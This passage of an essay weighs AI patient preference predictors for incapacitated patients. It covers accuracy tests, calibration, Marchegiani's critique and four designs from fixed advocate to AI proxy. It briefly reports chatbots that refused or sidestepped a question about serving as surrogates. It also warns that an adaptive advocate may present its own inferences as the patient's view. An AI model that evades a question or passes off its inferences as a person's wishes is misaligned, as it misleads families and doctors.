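That is humane in the case of needles, but it gives the software considerable power to decide which of a person's refusals count. The driver refused a ventilator because he had watched his wife die, and somebody could call that an irrational fear too. This approach also makes the P4 hard to test. If a patient refuses a medicine that the P4 recommends, a researcher can't tell from the mismatch whether the software made a mistake or found a deeper value.

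### What the tests have measured

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested software that predicts whether a person would want CPR if their heart stopped, using answers from 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a European survey on ageing. The software's developers included Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticised the P4. One version used demographic facts, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. The developers repeatedly trained the software on data from four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest. All three versions, none of which was a language model, predicted better than the participants' partners.

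The two most direct tests of a language model used artificial patients, whose answers researchers generated from statistical patterns in real patients' choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of the answers of 50 artificial cancer patients and asked it to predict the others. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, which they presented in May 2026, did the same for 605 artificial kidney patients choosing between two transplants.

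| Test | What the software knew | Best accuracy | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss adults, CPR | Survey data | 70.6% | About 65%, from predicting that everyone wants CPR |
| Artificial cancer patients | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% | 50%, from tossing a coin |
| Artificial kidney patients | 5 earlier choices | 80.0% | 50%, from tossing a coin |

The 65 percent in the first row comes from *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which used the same survey but a somewhat different sample. If the rate was similar among the 1,811 people, the best model was only about five percentage points more accurate than predicting the same answer for everyone. In the overestimation study, only 9.3 percent of respondents correctly judged the chance that a 70-year-old would survive CPR outside hospital, and those who overestimated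 it were more likely to want CPR. A perfect predictor of their answers would reproduce some choices based on a mistake.

In the cancer test, GPT-4 was right 53 percent of the time after seeing five earlier choices, barely better than chance, and 64 percent after seeing ten. It did best when the two treatments differed in obvious ways, which is when a doctor needs the least help. In the kidney test, it was right 75.5 percent of the time after seeing a single choice, so many of those questions probably had an answer that most patients would give. A rule such as "take the kidney that will work normally for longer" would be a harder baseline to beat than chance.

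Artificial patients also weigh only the listed features, whereas the driver might refuse dialysis because his wife died at the clinic. On the other hand, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. ACPAgent's 74.7 percent match with real people came mostly from repeating their previous answers.

A doctor also needs to know when to distrust a prediction. When a well-calibrated predictor reports 80 percent confidence, it is right about 80 percent of the time. In the kidney test, GPT-4's average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 with one earlier choice and about 79 with five, close to its actual accuracy. This is encouraging, but a model could match its average accuracy by reporting 79 every time, which would give the doctor no warning about a doubtful case. Cheng and colleagues say calibration needs further work.

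Both sides of the debate over the P4 cite a more impressive figure. Researchers from Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, then had a language model use each interview to answer survey questions as that person. According to Earp and colleagues, the model matched people's answers about 85 percent as often as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for instance, the model would have matched 68 percent, which is the usual figure for surrogates. Earp and colleagues nevertheless compare the 85 percent with the accuracy of surrogates, as if it were the share of answers the model got right. The survey also asked mostly about social attitudes, so the result is weak evidence about decisions on dialysis.

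Newer models need tests of whether they respond to a patient's values at all. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a useful method for testing GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave each model a medical case with no stated preferences, then added a sentence about the patient's values, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. They recorded each recommendation and asked the model whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values had influenced its answer. A model may mention the driver's hatred of hospitals and still recommend the treatment it would recommend to anyone. Comparing its recommendations with and without the stated preference would show this.

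The study of five chatbots as medical surrogates asked them whether a chatbot could serve as a patient's surrogate. According to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, it used models from 2024: ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Microsoft Copilot, LLaMA 3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Four rejected the idea and the other changed the subject. The human ethicist on the team was more open to it, provided that the chatbot conveyed the patient's likely wishes instead of its own opinion. The refusals reflect how developers had trained the chatbots to answer such questions. Because the study did not test prediction, it reveals very little about how well they could predict a patient's choice.

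### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that better test scores wouldn't justify using the P4. If the patient's data contain relevant evidence of what the patient would want, somebody should show that evidence to the people deciding, who then don't need a model to restate it. If the data contain no such evidence, the model has to fall back on patterns from its general training, so its answer only looks personal.

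Marchegiani's main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had recently told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain damaged and on a machine. The P4 would predict that she would refuse life support, but her original message is more useful because it shows when she said this, to whom and how seriously. In another version, her data contain nothing relevant, and the P4 confidently predicts that she would want life support.

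In the most realistic version, the evidence conflicts. Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She has recently told a friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the church's view to her family. A model fine-tuned on all of this would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. The people deciding would never see that she had expressed doubts in her most recent, private remarks.

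Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would find the passages closest in meaning to the doctor's question using vector search, which converts text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The doctor and family would see Alice's exact words, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment.

This is close to an advocate agent that may also search old emails, and it shares some of that agent's problems. The sorting already requires interpretation. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life support, and her remark that faith matters to her as evidence that she may have wanted it. Neither conclusion follows from the evidence, so the software should show such items unsorted or leave them out. Marchegiani also accepts that quoting messages is worse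 for privacy than giving a prediction, since a search for Alice's views on ventilators might reveal an affair. He suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

Earp and colleagues wrote their defence a month before Marchegiani's article appeared, but they address several of the same worries. They treat the risk that a model will fall back on its general training as a technical problem that developers can measure and reduce. They also argue that a P4 could give reasons that people can evaluate. In their example, it predicts that John would not want to be kept alive if he could not communicate, and cites an email about a friend's father, dated 6 June 1990, in which John wrote exactly that about himself.

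This example supports Marchegiani's position more than theirs. If the email exists, the family should read it themselves, and if the model invented or garbled it, the reason would mislead them. A fine-tuned model offers no reliable way to trace an answer back to its source, so the P4 would need a retriever to give trustworthy reasons.

But Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the evidence is personal but doesn't answer the question. Suppose the driver had answered thirty questions about how much tiredness, travel and time in hospital he would accept for an extra year of life, but none about dialysis. A retriever could display all thirty answers, but a doctor with ten minutes might not be able to combine them. A model might estimate that he would accept dialysis and point to the four answers that mattered most. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 this kind of task, and it did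 better than chance once it had enough examples.

Marchegiani might reply that the thirty answers are relevant evidence, so the doctor should examine them directly. But a doctor can have the evidence without knowing what conclusion it supports, and people often use statistical models to work that out. The model could also be given the answers in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, which would avoid most of the complaint about lost dates and sources.

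The dilemma still supports a good set of rules for any predictor. A predictor should show the person's own words before any estimate, list the evidence behind the estimate, and make no personal prediction without personal evidence. If it offers a population figure instead, it should label it as one. The case for fine-tuning a model on someone's whole digital life looks weak, but a predictor that works from a few dozen answers the person gave for this purpose is still worth testing.

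### Comparing four designs

The hospital's question about dialysis would lead to quite different results under four designs.

| | Fixed advocate | Adaptive advocate | Predictor advising a human | AI proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | Shows the closest statement and reports the gap | Argues from his recorded reasons | Estimates his choice | Makes a decision |
| Fidelity | High, though it may omit something relevant | Falls as it adds arguments he never made | Uncertain; 70 to 80 percent accuracy in the tests above | No better than its predictions |
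| Chance of correction | Good, since people can check his words | Poor if his words and the agent's mix | Fair, if the human thinks independently | Poor, unless someone can intervene before treatment |
| Accountability | The human who decides | The human, whom the agent may have swayed | The human, and the company for defects | Unclear, since no human made the decision |
| Burden on families | They still decide, with better evidence | They may face an insistent opponent | They may feel supported or pressured | They needn't decide, but may have to live with the result |

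The adaptive advocate is the least attractive of the four once the person has lost capacity. It departs from what he said, as a predictor does, but presents the result as advocacy instead of as an estimate with a stated chance of error. An agent that makes inferences should do so openly. Adaptation is much less worrying while he has capacity, because he can reject a bad inference.

A predictor could help or harm families. Refolo and colleagues describe interviews in which 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using one. The concerns raised included hospitals using predictors to limit expensive treatment. Critics of the P4 also worry that relatives will feel they have to prove the software wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify their views to doctors, and can choose to ignore the prediction. But a daughter who has just read that her father had an 83 percent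 chance of refusing dialysis may find that hard to ignore. Asking for her view before showing her the prediction would help, although Earp and colleagues concede that a conflict with the software could still distress her.

Patients seem open to using a predictor. In a survey of 1,169 people that Refolo and colleagues cite, 78.9 percent supported using one if they became incapacitated in a car accident, and 15.2 percent opposed it. The tool didn't exist, so their support may depend on how accurate they imagined it to be.

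### Which decisions, and for whom?

A fixed advocate is defensible for almost anyone who has left a record, because it takes no decision away from a human. It is enough on its own when the record clearly covers the situation.

A predictor makes more sense for choices that are easy to reverse. If the driver can't say what music he would like, software could pick a station based on his old habits, and staff could change it when he frowns. Even a small AI proxy would be acceptable here, with staff setting the options. But staff should ask him first, because they could use the software's predictions as an excuse for not noticing that his tastes have changed.

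Doctors can sometimes make even a serious decision reversible. For example, they could try dialysis for two weeks and watch how the patient copes. The model's prediction could be one reason for or against the trial, but once it was under way, the patient's own reactions would be better evidence than anything the model inferred from his past.

Withholding life-saving treatment requires much more confidence. Suppose the driver thinks that wrongly letting him die would be nine times as bad as wrongly treating him. If *p* is the probability that he would refuse, the expected harm is *p* from treating him and 9 × (1 − *p*) from withholding treatment. Withholding is better only if *p* is above 0.9. If he thought the first mistake only twice as bad, the threshold would be about 0.67. A person could set this ratio in advance, but the threshold would be meaningful only if the software's probabilities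 were well calibrated. Nobody has shown such calibration for real decisions by incapacitated patients, and accuracy of 70 to 80 percent on imagined decisions falls well short of showing it.

Testing a predictor against the driver's own answers while he still has capacity could give some reason to trust it. He might answer forty questions, with thirty of the answers given to the software and the other ten held back for it to predict. If it gets eight right, its true accuracy on similar questions could still be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so the test would catch a terrible predictor but couldn't confirm a good one. Earp and colleagues also mention a suggestion that predictions could fill in a draft directive for the person to edit. That seems the best use of the technology, as long as the person answers the questions himself before seeing the draft. He can then keep the correct guesses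 as his own recorded decisions and throw out the wrong ones.

People with no surrogate and little record of their wishes have the most to gain from a predictor. But nobody else would catch its errors about them, so a second doctor or an ethics committee should review any serious decision that relies on its prediction. Someone with an attentive and well-informed daughter has much less to gain. For a person who has never had capacity, there is no earlier choice to reconstruct, and a model trained on other people's choices would add little to a careful judgement of what is good for them.

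The case for a full AI proxy is strongest for someone like the driver, if he has nobody to appoint, understands the software's errors and still prefers it to a stranger. Even if the law allowed an AI proxy to make medical decisions, a stranger such as a doctor or guardian would have a clear advantage, because they could read the driver's statements and the model's estimate, then visit him and find something that neither contains. An AI proxy would have to be considerably more accurate than current predictors to make up for the lack of that visit. Until then, the driver would do better with a predictor that advises the stranger, who could also be required to write down their reasons for rejecting its advice.
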